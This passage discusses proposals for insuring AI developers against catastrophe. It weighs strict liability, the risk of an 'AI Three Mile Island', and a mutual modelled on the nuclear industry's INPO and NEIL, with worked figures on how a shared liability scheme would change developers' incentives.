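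Trout accepts that insurers sometimes hide evidence of negligence, and proposes making developers liable for catastrophes even if they were not negligent. Insurers would then gain less by hiding such evidence and more by preventing accidents. Trout also notes that cyber insurance has become profitable, but this is weak evidence that it makes companies safer, because an insurer can profit by charging enough and excluding the worst risks.

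### Do AI developers share one another's fate?

A disaster caused by one AI developer could lead to strict rules for all of them, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for a generation. Trout calls this possibility an "AI Three Mile Island". Every developer would benefit from preventing it, but each would rather let its rivals pay for the safety work. Nuclear utilities were in the same position and did little about it until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

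Developers also have more to gain from a rival's troubles than nuclear utilities do. When Peach Bottom closed, its customers stayed with Philadelphia Electric, which bought electricity elsewhere. A company that loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another. Suppose a security failure at one developer sends $1 billion of business to a competitor but also creates a 5% chance of new restrictions that would cost the competitor $10 billion. The expected cost of the restrictions is $500 million, so the competitor still gains $500 million on average. It would benefit from preventing only its rival's worst accidents.

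Utilities lend each other inspectors and compare their plants in detail. AI developers would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff study an unreleased model, or to send their best engineers to help a competitor pass a review. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected oil companies to have similar worries about an INPO of their own, because they compete more and use more varied technology than utilities do. A body for AI could rely on permanent staff instead, but it would need more money and would lose some of the peer pressure that makes INPO's grades matter.

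An AI mutual could by contract make its members share the cost of one another's disasters. If each of five developers paid a premium of $50 million and the mutual had NEIL's right to demand ten times that after a disaster, each could owe another $500 million for a mistake by one of the others, so all would have a reason to want the mutual to inspect everyone carefully. NEIL makes members keep a good credit rating or put up collateral so that they can pay, which could be difficult for a young developer that is losing money. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $500 million would be only 1% of that, and the amount might have to be several times larger before the developer cared much about its rivals' safety.
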